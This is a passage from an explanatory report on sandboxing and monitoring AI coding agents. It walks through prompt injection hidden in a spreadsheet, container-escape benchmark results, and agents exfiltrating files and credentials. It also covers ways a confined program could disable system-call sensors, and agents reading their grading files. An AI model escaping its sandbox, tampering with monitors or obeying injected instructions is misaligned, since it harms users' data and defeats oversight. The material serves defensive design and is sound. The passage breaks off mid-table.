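A container depends on the shared kernel and on the software that creates it. Docker creates containers using a program called runc and a background service that normally runs with administrator rights. Both runc and the kernel have had security flaws. In CVE-2024-21626, runc left a host folder open to the new container, which version 1.1.12 fixed. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a kernel flaw in Linux 5.8 and later, let a program overwrite files it had permission only to read. Linux 5.10.102, 5.15.25 and 5.16.11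 fixed it.

Containers can also fail because they are misconfigured. Docker's "privileged" mode removes most of the protection, and developers sometimes give a container access to Docker's control channel so that it can manage other containers. A program that can send commands to Docker effectively has administrator rights on the host.

### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the confined program and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go. It receives the confined program's system calls and carries out most of them with its own code for files, processes and networking.

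When the injected program calls `openat`, the Sentry searches the sandbox's file tree and returns an error. The host kernel never receives the request. The Sentry also handles `connect`, returning an error because no network is available. When the program calls `execve`, the Sentry loads the new program into the same sandbox.

To escape, an attacker would normally need to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host's kernel. The second flaw is hard to exploit because a seccomp filter limits the Sentry to a short list of host calls. Seccomp suits the Sentry much better than it suits Python, because the Sentry is one known program and its developers can work out exactly which calls it needs.

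The extra kernel slows system calls, which most affects programs that open many small files. The Sentry also doesn't implement all of Linux, so some software fails or needs changes. Because all system calls pass through the Sentry, it is a convenient place to record them.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine uses processor features that let a complete guest kernel run without control of the real memory or devices. A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start fast and run one workload. Amazon built Firecracker to run microVMs for services in which code from many customers runs on the same computers.

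The analyst's program calls the guest kernel. Its request for the credential file fails there because the guest's disk doesn't contain the file. Its network connection also fails there if Firecracker hasn't given the guest a network card. The guest kernel starts the other program as usual, but that program runs inside the microVM and stops when the microVM shuts down.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the processor, in Firecracker, or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Firecracker imitates only a handful of simple devices, so it has far less code to attack than a virtual machine built to run any operating system. Amazon wrote it in Rust and confines it with namespaces and seccomp so that a flaw in it wouldn't immediately expose the host.

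A virtual machine protects only what stays outside it. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reported in July that an agent in Anthropic's Claude Cowork could leave its virtual machine and read and write files across a user's Mac. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), Anthropic closed the vulnerability report as informative without a fix, reportedly because the underlying flaw was in Linux, not Cowork. However, the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default.

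### The mechanisms side by side

The table shows where each mechanism stops the injected program. The final column lists the code in which a flaw could undo the refusal.

| Mechanism | Credential file | Connection | Another program | Code that must be free of exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces with bubblewrap | Kernel finds no such path | Kernel finds no route | Starts inside the sandbox | Host kernel, bubblewrap |
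| Seccomp | Looks the same as the budget | Kernel refuses the socket | Allowed or refused for all programs alike | Host kernel |
| Landlock | Kernel denies access | Kernel can refuse TCP ports | Starts only from permitted folders | Host kernel |
| Seatbelt | Kernel denies access | Kernel denies access | Refused, or starts under the same profile | macOS kernel, permitted services |
| Docker container | Kernel finds no such path | Succeeds unless someone turns the network off | Starts inside the container | Host kernel, runc, Docker's service |
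| gVisor | Sentry finds no such path | Sentry finds no network | Starts inside the sandbox | Sentry, and the host calls it can make |
| Firecracker microVM | Guest kernel finds no such path | Guest has no network card | Starts inside the microVM | Processor, KVM, Firecracker |

Most of these mechanisms let a program start other programs, as a coding agent must to be useful, but they apply the same limits to each new process. OpenAI gives this as a reason for relying on the operating system, because an agent's command may start a package manager, which then starts a compiler.

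### Start-up costs

Setting up namespaces, seccomp, Landlock or Seatbelt takes a few extra system calls, which add little to Python's own startup time. A container takes longer because Docker also has to prepare a file system and a network. The comparison table that Pydantic published with Monty lists startup times of 195 milliseconds for a Docker container, about 1,033 for a hosted sandbox service and 0.06 for Monty. These figures come from Monty's vendor, and the one for Monty may not describe the current version, which uses worker processes. Amazon, the vendor of Firecracker, reports a delay of up to 125 milliseconds before the guest's first program begins.

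These delays matter if an agent starts a new sandbox for every program. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran about 42 programs per task. At Pydantic's figures, starting a new container for each would add about 8 seconds to a task, and starting a new hosted sandbox for each would add about 43 seconds. Keeping one sandbox for the whole task means waiting only once. It also lets a program use files or running processes left by an earlier one, which agents often need. But different users shouldn't share a sandbox, just as they shouldn't share one of Monty's workers.

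### What coding agents use

Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven coding agents as they stood in July 2026. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI come with sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, and Claude Code has an optional sandbox. OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent can run their commands in containers. Hermes lets the user choose among six places to run commands, including Docker and remote machines, but applies no operating-system limits when it runs them locally. Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw have no built-in sandbox.

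Among these, Codex has the most developed sandbox. By July it had switched from Landlock to bubblewrap on Linux, keeping Landlock only as a fallback. Bubblewrap can make a folder read-only inside a writable one, which is awkward with Landlock, whose rules only add permissions. Codex uses this to protect the `.git` folder, where version-control software keeps its settings and scripts. If a sandboxed program could change a script there, the developer might later run it outside the sandbox without knowing. Gemini CLI has a lighter design that uses tools already on the computer and removes environment variables that look like credentials before each command.

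Sandboxing has been harder on Windows, where OpenAI found no ready-made equivalent to Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Codex and Gemini CLI build their own limits from restricted tokens, which are reduced sets of rights that Windows can attach to a process. Claude Code runs commands on Windows without a sandbox unless the user installs the program inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux.

#### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

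Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. Commands can read files, change those in the current project and run other programs, and Codex asks the user before exceeding these permissions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off unless the user enables it. Users can also remove the sandbox by choosing a mode whose name begins with "danger".

In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. Anthropic says it confines only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and local tool servers also run outside the sandbox. To put all of these inside one boundary, Anthropic suggests enclosing the whole Claude Code process, for example in a container or virtual machine.

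Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a setting that makes the program exit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. A user who has allowed every command beginning with `curl`, a common download tool, has therefore also allowed `curl` to run outside the sandbox. Another setting turns off these retries.

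Developers may disable a sandbox that blocks their usual tools, and retrying a single command outside the sandbox is better than that. But a boundary that disappears when a package is missing is a poor safeguard for an unattended agent, and Anthropic provides stricter settings for organisations that need a firm boundary.

On default settings, both sandboxes would let the injected program read the analyst's credential file. They mostly restrict writing to files, and each product needs an extra setting to block reads outside the project or of particular secrets. The program would still fail to send the credentials out, because Codex has no network access by default and Claude Code asks before a command contacts a new domain. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both files and network access, because a program with unrestricted network access can send out whatever it reads, and one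 that can write anywhere can change the files that enforce the network limit.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether models can break out of containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each of which gives the model a command line inside a container with a deliberate weakness. The researchers instruct the model to escape but don't tell it what the weakness is. The model succeeds if it reports a piece of text from a file outside the container.

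The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the file is on that virtual machine's disk. A model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine, so the team could study real escapes without putting its own computers at risk.

Eight of the weaknesses are in how the container runtime was configured or built, six are in the kernel or its settings, and four are in Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. The six easiest are mostly configuration mistakes, such as a privileged container or an exposed Docker control channel, and would take a professional less than half an hour. The seven tasks at level 3 include known flaws in runc and the kernel. The five hardest need longer chains of steps.

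In March 2026 the team reported results for nine models, with five attempts at each task. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did best, escaping in about half of their attempts. At level 3, each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. These percentages imply that both escaped in nearly every attempt at the six easiest tasks. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of all attempts and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Many attempts cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

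GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusal seems at least as likely an explanation, because about 46% of its runs contained language typical of a refusal, and it stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed runs.

These results went out of date within two months. The team added newer models to the paper, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, apparently because the model's attack had crashed it. If it made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, it escaped in about 84% of its attempts.

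Part of this jump comes from a larger budget. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens, the units in which models read and write text, while the earlier ones could use 2.5 million. Success in the first round rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 might have solved some of the harder tasks with 40 times as many tokens. The paper also compares two different measures, Opus 4.5's 56% success rate and the share of tasks that Mythos Preview solved at least once, which was 100%. Even so, a container with one of these weaknesses can no longer be expected to hold a leading model that tries to get out, and stronger models have appeared since.

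The tests provide less evidence about containers without such weaknesses. The team planted every weakness, some of them in kernels many years old, and nobody was monitoring for attacks. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape in the first round used a weakness that was already public. Careful configuration and promptly installed updates would have removed the intended routes. Careful configuration is difficult, though. While building the benchmark, the team found four escape routes it hadn't intended, and in two of them models logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with default credentials that the team had left in place.

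### Is a shared kernel acceptable?

Programs confined by Bubblewrap, Landlock or ordinary containers still call the host's kernel. Security specialists disagree about whether this arrangement is good enough for code written by a model.

Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks a container alone generally isn't enough. It advises using a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove further rights. The Linux kernel consists of tens of millions of lines of C, a confined Python program can reach much of it, and one suitable flaw is enough to undo every limit the kernel enforces. Oren Yomtov, who studied Claude Cowork, told The Hacker News that a system is probably exposed at any moment to some flaw that lets a program gain administrator rights, because fixes take time to reach it. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers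 treat plain Docker as insufficient by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, which is for developers who build their own agents, likewise recommends isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, with a separate one for each user whose data must stay private.

Developers who accept a shared kernel usually point to performance and compatibility. In a sandbox like the one in Codex, an agent can work on a developer's real project with the compilers and tools already installed. A virtual machine needs its own copies of them, reserves memory and has to share the project's files with the host, which creates a new opening for attacks. It may not be available on a rented cloud server, because the server is often one itself and many providers don't let customers run another inside it. A developer who finds this stronger option too inconvenient may end up with no sandbox, which was the case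 for five of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined.

They can also argue that most real failures have simpler causes than a kernel flaw. The tasks that models solved most reliably in SandboxEscapeBench depended on configuration mistakes, and virtual machines can be misconfigured too, for example with a badly chosen shared folder. The benchmark didn't cover escapes from virtual machines, so it doesn't show how well they would have done.

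The argument from public flaws depends on the assumption that attackers must rely on flaws a careful administrator has already fixed. It is getting weaker because models are getting better at writing attacks, which shortens the time between a flaw's publication and a working attack. In one round of testing, leading models had no successes on the hardest kernel tasks. In another round a few months later, they had at least one success on each task, though with a much larger budget.

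The right choice depends mainly on what else uses the kernel. If the analyst's agent runs on her own laptop, a well-configured sandbox with a shared kernel would stop the attack in the spreadsheet, and there are no other customers to protect. An attacker would need a working kernel exploit to get her key, which is much harder to produce than a line of hidden text. A company that runs code for thousands of strangers on the same computers has more at risk, because any customer can try an exploit and a single successful one could expose all of them. For that company, the extra isolation of a microVM is worth the tenth of a second or so it takes to start.

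## What can an agent still do when the sandbox holds?

An agent can leak a user's files without escaping its sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one such attack, which outsiders reported to the company. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was running in a virtual machine with access to one folder of the user's files. A file in the folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network rules allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped the attack.

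A correct sandbox keeps a program within a policy, the set of actions that somebody decided to allow, so it does not stop a harmful action that the policy allows. For example, the agent's code can send data to an approved destination or misuse a credential that it finds in the sandbox. It can write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox then acts on. It can also call a host function or permitted service to do something that the sandbox forbids it to do itself.

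### Approved destinations

An egress allowlist usually works through a proxy, a program that makes network connections on behalf of others. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the steps on Linux:

1. The sandboxed command starts with no route to the network except through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect it to a host, such as `github.com`.
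3. The proxy compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied hosts.
4. The proxy looks up the host's address. It refuses if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the one from which a cloud server can fetch its own credentials.
5. If the checks succeed, the proxy connects and passes data in both directions.

A program allowed to contact `github.com` to download a library may also be able to upload the analyst's figures to a stranger's project, because a hostname identifies the service and not the account. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns about allowing such broad domains. It also warns that the proxy normally relies on the hostname the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the connection, so code can sometimes reach a different site behind the same large network. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, which documents another project's agent sandbox, lists the same attack among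 those it doesn't defend against.

After the Cowork report, Anthropic began to treat each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because each entry permits everything the service can do for a visitor. The company added a second proxy, which passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. Anthropic says the proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

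Vercel, a cloud company that rents out microVMs for running agents' code, puts its firewall on the host instead. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that this prevents code with full administrator rights inside the microVM from switching the firewall off. The firewall can limit requests by path and method as well as by hostname, so a program might be allowed to submit a result to a service but not read anything from it. It also filters the lookups that turn hostnames into addresses, since a lookup also sends a message outside.

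A developer can also limit when code has network access. Tuttle suggests allowing access to a package registry while trusted setup code installs libraries, then blocking it before the model's code runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model can list the hosts a command needs, and an approved list applies only to that command.

Narrow rules take work, because somebody has to find out which hosts and requests each task needs. They can also block connections that should work. Most database drivers ignore the settings that direct programs to Claude Code's proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. To check paths and methods, the proxy has to decrypt traffic, so the sandbox must trust certificates the proxy creates, and the proxy can read everything in those requests. These problems help explain why developers leave networks open. Vercel's default policy in March 2026 gave a sandbox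 unrestricted internet access, although the company suggested blocking all access for agents that work on private data.

The filter can also fail. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent use certificate checks to leak data through an approved server. AIR said Vercel needed time to find a patch, and Vercel did not immediately comment (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

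### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose the analyst's sandbox blocks the network but lets programs write anywhere in her home folder. The injected program can read her credential file but can't send it. But it can change a script that her command shell runs whenever she opens a new window. The next time she opens one, the attacker's addition runs outside the sandbox, with her network access.

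With the limits reversed, the program can open no file except the spreadsheet, but it can contact any machine. Her key is safe, but the program can send the whole spreadsheet to an outside server and probe other computers on the company's network.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gave this dependence as the reason for building both limits into Claude Code's sandbox. It also reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, and Anthropic's employees may not be typical users.

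Anthropic repeats the 84% figure in a later account of its products and adds that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, which it attributes partly to fatigue. A high approval rate could also mean that most requests were harmless, but the earlier test in which paid testers missed most dangerous commands supports Anthropic's explanation. If people approve nearly everything, removing most prompts reduces protection only slightly. But commands that nobody reviews can now do anything the policy allows, so mistakes in the policy matter more.

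### Credentials inside the sandbox

Agents often need to log in to services. The easiest way to let them is to put an access key in an environment variable, which every program in the sandbox can then read. Keys can also end up there by accident, because programs normally inherit the variables of the shell that started them. According to Apache Magpie's documentation, a session can pick up cloud and GitHub keys this way without the agent opening a credential file.

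A copied key is also more dangerous than a single bad request, because the attacker can use it from another computer after the sandbox has gone. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but also contained a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic argues that the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox without the credential file would have stopped the theft however convincing the prompt was.

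The agent may still need the service, though. One solution is to keep the real key outside the sandbox and add it to requests on their way out. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it handles Git, the usual version-control software, like this:

1. The Git program in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential that Anthropic made for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the requested operation, for example whether the agent is uploading changes only to the branch set for the task.
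3. The proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

Vercel's firewall and a feature of Cloudflare's sandboxes (Cloudflare, 2026) add credentials in a similar way. Cloudflare lets developers give each sandbox a different credential and replace it without restarting anything. Both companies create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox so that they can decrypt and change its requests.

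Claude Code also offers masking on a user's own computer. A sandboxed program receives a placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy substitutes the real key in requests to permitted hosts. If the program sends the placeholder to an attacker, the key is not revealed.

Masking has limits. Amazon's cloud service requires a signature calculated from the contents of each request, so the proxy has to calculate a new one after substituting the real key. It can't do this for some requests, such as streaming uploads, so they fail. On a Mac, Claude Code can't present a masked copy of a credential file, so it blocks the file, and any tool that needs the file stops working. The user also has to list every credential, because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to hide.

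These designs stop the program from copying the key, but it can still use the key through the proxy. If the analyst's key can delete invoices and the proxy attaches it to every request, the injected program can delete invoices without knowing the key. The developer has to limit the permitted requests or use a key with fewer rights. Cowork gives each virtual machine a token with reduced rights for one session, and the company can cancel that token without affecting the user's main login.

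### Files that somebody trusts later

A coding agent has to write files, and other programs read or run them. An editor loads project settings, Git runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, and a developer runs the tests. If any of this happens outside the sandbox, a file the agent wrote can affect the host without the agent leaving its folder.

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, written for the company Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe escapes they found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. They report that in almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe.

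One defence is to make the riskiest files read-only, as Codex does with the `.git` folder. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, editor settings, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration. A user can't exempt any of them without turning off all the sandbox's file limits. But ordinary Git operations, such as merging two versions of a project, sometimes fail because they need to replace a protected file.

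This is a blocklist, so it can omit something. It also can't include the project's source code, because the agent's job is to change that code. A developer who runs the finished program outside the sandbox is trusting a file that the agent wrote, however well the sandbox protects the settings. Reading the changes or first running the program in its own sandbox would help, but both take time.

Exceptions to the sandbox create the same problem. Claude Code lets users name commands that should run outside it, which some people need for Docker. Anthropic warns that Docker may then act on a project configuration file that Claude can edit. A user who meant to trust only Docker has then also trusted whatever the agent writes in that file.

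A project can contain such a file before the agent starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. In one case, Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up and ran a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying this step until the user agrees.

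A fresh sandbox for each task removes files left by earlier tasks. The claude.ai website does this by giving each session a temporary file system, but users then lose the persistent workspace that longer projects need. A fresh sandbox helps less if the developer attaches the same project folder every time. Anthropic expects attackers to target files that agents reload at each start, such as saved memories and notes, because one successful injection would affect every later session.

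Limits on a shared folder can reduce the damage. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or in a mode that allows changes but not deletion. The last mode protects against an agent that deletes the analyst's records by mistake, but the agent can still overwrite them with nonsense.

### The confused deputy

In security research, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own rights because someone else asked it to. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the term, which happened at a company that rented out time on its computers.

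The company's compiler collected statistics about its use and stored them in a system folder, so the administrators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

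The compiler had both the user's rights and its own. It should have used the user's rights to save the debugging information and its own to save the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which rights to use. Hardy explains that having the compiler check filenames would fail because the billing file was not the only sensitive file, administrators could add others at any time, and some users had good reasons to save files in that folder.

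The company then added a way for a program to choose between its two sets of rights, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file had also become so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

His preferred solution is a capability, a single object that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file and would not need to look up either file by name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

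A host function can be a confused deputy too, as the `read_file` function was when the injected program gave it the path of the credential file. A function that saves a report under any name the program chooses has the same weakness. Pydantic advises developers to check a host function's arguments as they would any untrusted input. The function could reject every name except `report.txt`, which is a reasonable check when there is only one valid answer. It becomes harder to get right when users need to choose folders and names. A version closer to Hardy's solution removes the choice:

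```python
def make_save_report(report_file):
    def save_report(text):
        report_file.write(text)
    return save_report
```

The application opens the correct file and gives the program only the inner function, which takes no filename that the program could misuse. This is less flexible, because an agent that needs a second file has to ask the application for another function.

The sandbox's memory limit doesn't cover host functions, so a program could make one handle an enormous amount of data unless that function has its own limit. Pydantic gives the example of a function that supplies random bytes, which needs a cap because it allocates them in the host's memory.

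Services outside the application can also act as deputies, using their own rights to carry out a program's requests. Docker's background service does this for any program that can send it commands, and a proxy that adds credentials can make requests that the program couldn't make alone. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, a permitted service became part of the boundary. A developer has to consider what each permitted service can do with its rights, which is much harder than listing the services.

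Claude Code has a less obvious gap of this kind. Its allowlist for sandboxed commands doesn't limit the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. If a sandboxed program printed confidential figures, the agent loop would return them to the model. A compromised agent could then put the figures in a web address and request it with the fetching tool, if that tool's permission rules allowed it.

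### The spreadsheet under a sensible policy

Return to the analyst, and suppose her task is to compare the supplier's new prices with the company's past orders and write a summary. Her company has chosen this policy:

- The program can read a copy of the spreadsheet and write one plain-text report.
- It can contact only the company's purchasing service, through a proxy that adds her key and permits only requests to read this supplier's orders.
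- The agent has no other tools for email, web pages or files.
- The sandbox disappears after the task, and only the report leaves it.

The hidden text in the spreadsheet still compromises the agent. The table shows what the agent's program can then do even if every part of the sandbox works correctly.

| What the program tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the credential file | The sandbox contains no such file |
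| Connect to the attacker's machine | The proxy refuses the destination |
| Start another program | It runs under the same limits and ends with the sandbox |
| Place an order with the analyst's key | The proxy refuses the request |
| Leave a script for a later task | The script disappears with the sandbox |
| Read this supplier's past orders | Succeeds |
| Write false figures in the report | Succeeds |

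The policy stops the original theft, but a dishonest supplier may not need the analyst's key. If prices have risen by 12%, the supplier could use the hidden text to instruct the model to report a rise of 2%. The analyst might then renew a contract that she would otherwise have questioned. The sandbox can't block the false report without also blocking an accurate one, because the programs that produce them read the same data and write a number to the same file.

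The analyst herself could also leak the order records without noticing. Suppose they include a note about the highest price the company would accept. The supplier knows what the company ordered but doesn't know that price. The program could include the note in the report, and the analyst might forward the report to the supplier without spotting it. Restricting reports to plain text prevents white-on-white text and active formulas, but it also rules out charts and formatting, and the program could still add the note as an ordinary sentence deep in the report.

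If another agent reads the report the next day, any injected instructions in it also become part of that agent's input. Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove the hidden text from the first model's conversation, so the analyst should start a new conversation for her next task.

Small changes to the policy would let the program do more. If the proxy permitted every request to the purchasing service, the program could place orders in the analyst's name. If it permitted reading all orders, the report could include other suppliers' prices. Either setting would save the company some work, because one rule could cover many tasks.

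The company could catch the false price by calculating the change separately, with ordinary code that reads only the numerical columns and never passes the supplier's text to a model. Somebody would have to write that code and update it when suppliers change their spreadsheets. That is probably worth doing before the company renews a large contract, but doing it for a routine weekly summary would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

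## What do system-call records reveal, and what do they miss?

A record of what the analyst's program did would show her company which files it opened, which machines it tried to contact and which other programs it started, including any attempts that the sandbox refused. Recording would not stop the program from writing a false price into her report. Engineers call the software that collects such records a sensor. Its position determines how much it can record and whether the program can interfere with it.

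### ptrace and the Linux audit system

Fu and colleagues used ptrace in their contest sandbox to end a program at its first forbidden call, but ptrace can also record calls without ending the program. It stops the program before and after each call, and at each stop a second process, called the tracer, can read the program's memory. The common tool strace prints one line for each call. These stops make ptrace slow for programs that make many calls.

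A sandboxed program cannot interfere with a tracer that runs outside the sandbox under another account. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead ran strace inside each agent's container, which kept the records of different sessions apart. In a check of 30 sessions, running three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong log. But the container needed permission to trace processes, and a malicious agent could use that permission to disable the tracer. The log would show the attempt, though the team's detectors did not check for it.

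The Linux audit system records system calls in the kernel. An administrator loads rules that specify what to record, such as every attempt to open a file in a certain folder. When a call matches a rule, the kernel creates a record and passes it to a background program, auditd, which writes it to disk. A program without administrator rights can't change the rules or the log, but it may be able to make so many calls that auditd falls behind, and the kernel can then drop records. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the overhead of such auditing to copying records out of the kernel and switching between processes.

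### Sensors built on eBPF

An eBPF sensor attaches programs to chosen events in the kernel, such as the start of a process. These programs can discard irrelevant events immediately, so the kernel copies less data to user space.

Falco, a widely used open-source sensor, passes system calls to an ordinary program that checks them against rules, such as one that raises an alert when a command shell starts inside a container. Tetragon, another open-source sensor, does more of its filtering inside the kernel and can kill a process from there.

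The recorded program can't alter these sensors unless it gains administrator rights on the machine or exploits a flaw in the kernel. Cui and colleagues state that their eBPF sensor relies on the kernel, the eBPF verifier, and the privileged program that loads the sensor. A sandbox escape through the kernel could therefore also stop the sensor from recording what happens next.

### gVisor and virtual machines

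A sensor on the host is less useful if the sandbox has its own kernel. With gVisor, the sensor records only the calls made by gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, and not the program's. gVisor therefore has trace points inside the Sentry, which send selected events to a separate monitoring process. A program can't change them without first taking control of the Sentry.

A sensor has to run inside a microVM's guest to record the program's system calls. Code that gains administrator rights in the guest can switch that sensor off. A proxy or firewall on the host would still record the guest's network connections, but not the files the program opened.

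Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, used this arrangement to study coding agents. They ran each agent in a microVM and recorded the system calls and network traffic of every process it started. Recording began after setup and stopped before the system collected the results, so neither step was recorded as the agent's behaviour.

### Python's audit hooks

Python can also report on itself. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, a design document for the language, proposed audit hooks, which became part of Python in version 3.8. A hook is a function that Python calls just before certain operations, such as opening a file, importing a module or turning text into code. The shortest example prints every event:

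```python
import sys
sys.addaudithook(print)
```

A hook receives information that never reaches the kernel. A program that decodes a disguised string and runs it as code may not make a system call, but Python passes the decoded text to the hook. This would help with programs that assemble names while they run, which defeated several of the static checks. Dower also points out that a company may monitor the download tool `curl` but miss a Python program that downloads the same file through Python's own library.

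Python offers no way to remove an audit hook, and an application can install one before any of the model's code runs. But the hook runs in the same process as the program it monitors. Code that can write to that process's memory could disable it, and a library written in C can make system calls without triggering the hook. If the program starts another program, the hook can record the start but nothing the new program does.

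A hook can stop an operation by raising an error, but Dower rejects using hooks to build a sandbox, noting that many people had tried to sandbox CPython and "each past attempt has failed". Some people still built a sandbox from hooks for a security competition, and participants reported several problems to Python's security team. Victor Stinner, the developer who had abandoned pysandbox, replied that the hooks' design explicitly excluded sandboxes (vstinner, 2021).

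| Sensor | Position | What a program would need in order to tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Separate process | Access to the tracer, which is easier if both share a container |
| Linux audit system | Kernel and a background program | Administrator rights or a kernel flaw |
| Falco and Tetragon | Kernel and a background program | Administrator rights or a kernel flaw |
| gVisor's trace points | The Sentry | Control of the Sentry |
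| Python's audit hooks | The same Python process | Access to that process's memory |

### The spreadsheet job on record

Here is an invented record of the analyst's original job on a laptop with no sandbox. It leaves out the hundreds of calls that Python makes to load its libraries. Each line gives the time in seconds, the process number, the call and its result.

```text
0.000  412  execve   python3 summarise.py                 ok
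0.212  412  openat   /home/ana/work/supplier.xlsx  read   ok
0.340  412  openat   /home/ana/work/summary.txt    write  ok
0.341  412  write    summary.txt, 640 bytes               ok
0.344  412  exit     0
```

And here is the same job after the hidden text has compromised the agent:

```text
0.000  412  execve   python3 summarise.py                 ok
0.212  412  openat   /home/ana/work/supplier.xlsx  read   ok
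0.231  412  openat   /home/ana/.cloud/credentials  read   ok
0.238  412  connect  203.0.113.20, port 443               ok
0.305  412  sendto   203.0.113.20, 1180 bytes             ok
0.309  413  execve   /home/ana/work/helper                ok
0.340  412  openat   /home/ana/work/summary.txt    write  ok
0.341  412  write    summary.txt, 640 bytes               ok
0.344  412  exit     0
```

The compromised run has four extra lines, in which the program opens the credential file, connects to an unfamiliar machine, sends it data and starts another program. Process 413 has no `exit` line, so it was still running when the record ended. The record shows the amount of data sent but not its content, because the program encrypted the data before making the call.

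In a well-configured sandbox, the lines for the credential file and the connection would still appear, but with errors instead of `ok`. These can be the most useful lines in a record, because a program that summarises a spreadsheet has little reason to attempt either operation.

The false report barely changes the system-call record. If the program writes that prices rose by 2% instead of 12%, the summary is one character shorter, so the record shows 639 bytes instead of 640.

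System-call records can also reveal problems in runs that looked harmless. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. In 18% of the cases where all three runs passed the usual tests of the result, the agent had done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used to grade it. An agent's own log can miss such behaviour because it may list a helper script as a single command without recording what the script did.

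### The gap in meaning

An `openat` line shows that a program opened the credential file, but not why. If the analyst had asked the agent to upload her spreadsheet to the company's cloud storage, a program that did only that would have opened the same file and made a similar connection.

King and colleagues collected 4,047 agent sessions, some with planted attacks. They kept the system calls and the application's evidence, which consisted of the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the transcript. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to recognise the attacks from the system calls, the application's evidence or both.

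The table gives average scores for three kinds of attack. A score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen attack-free session. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Attack | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
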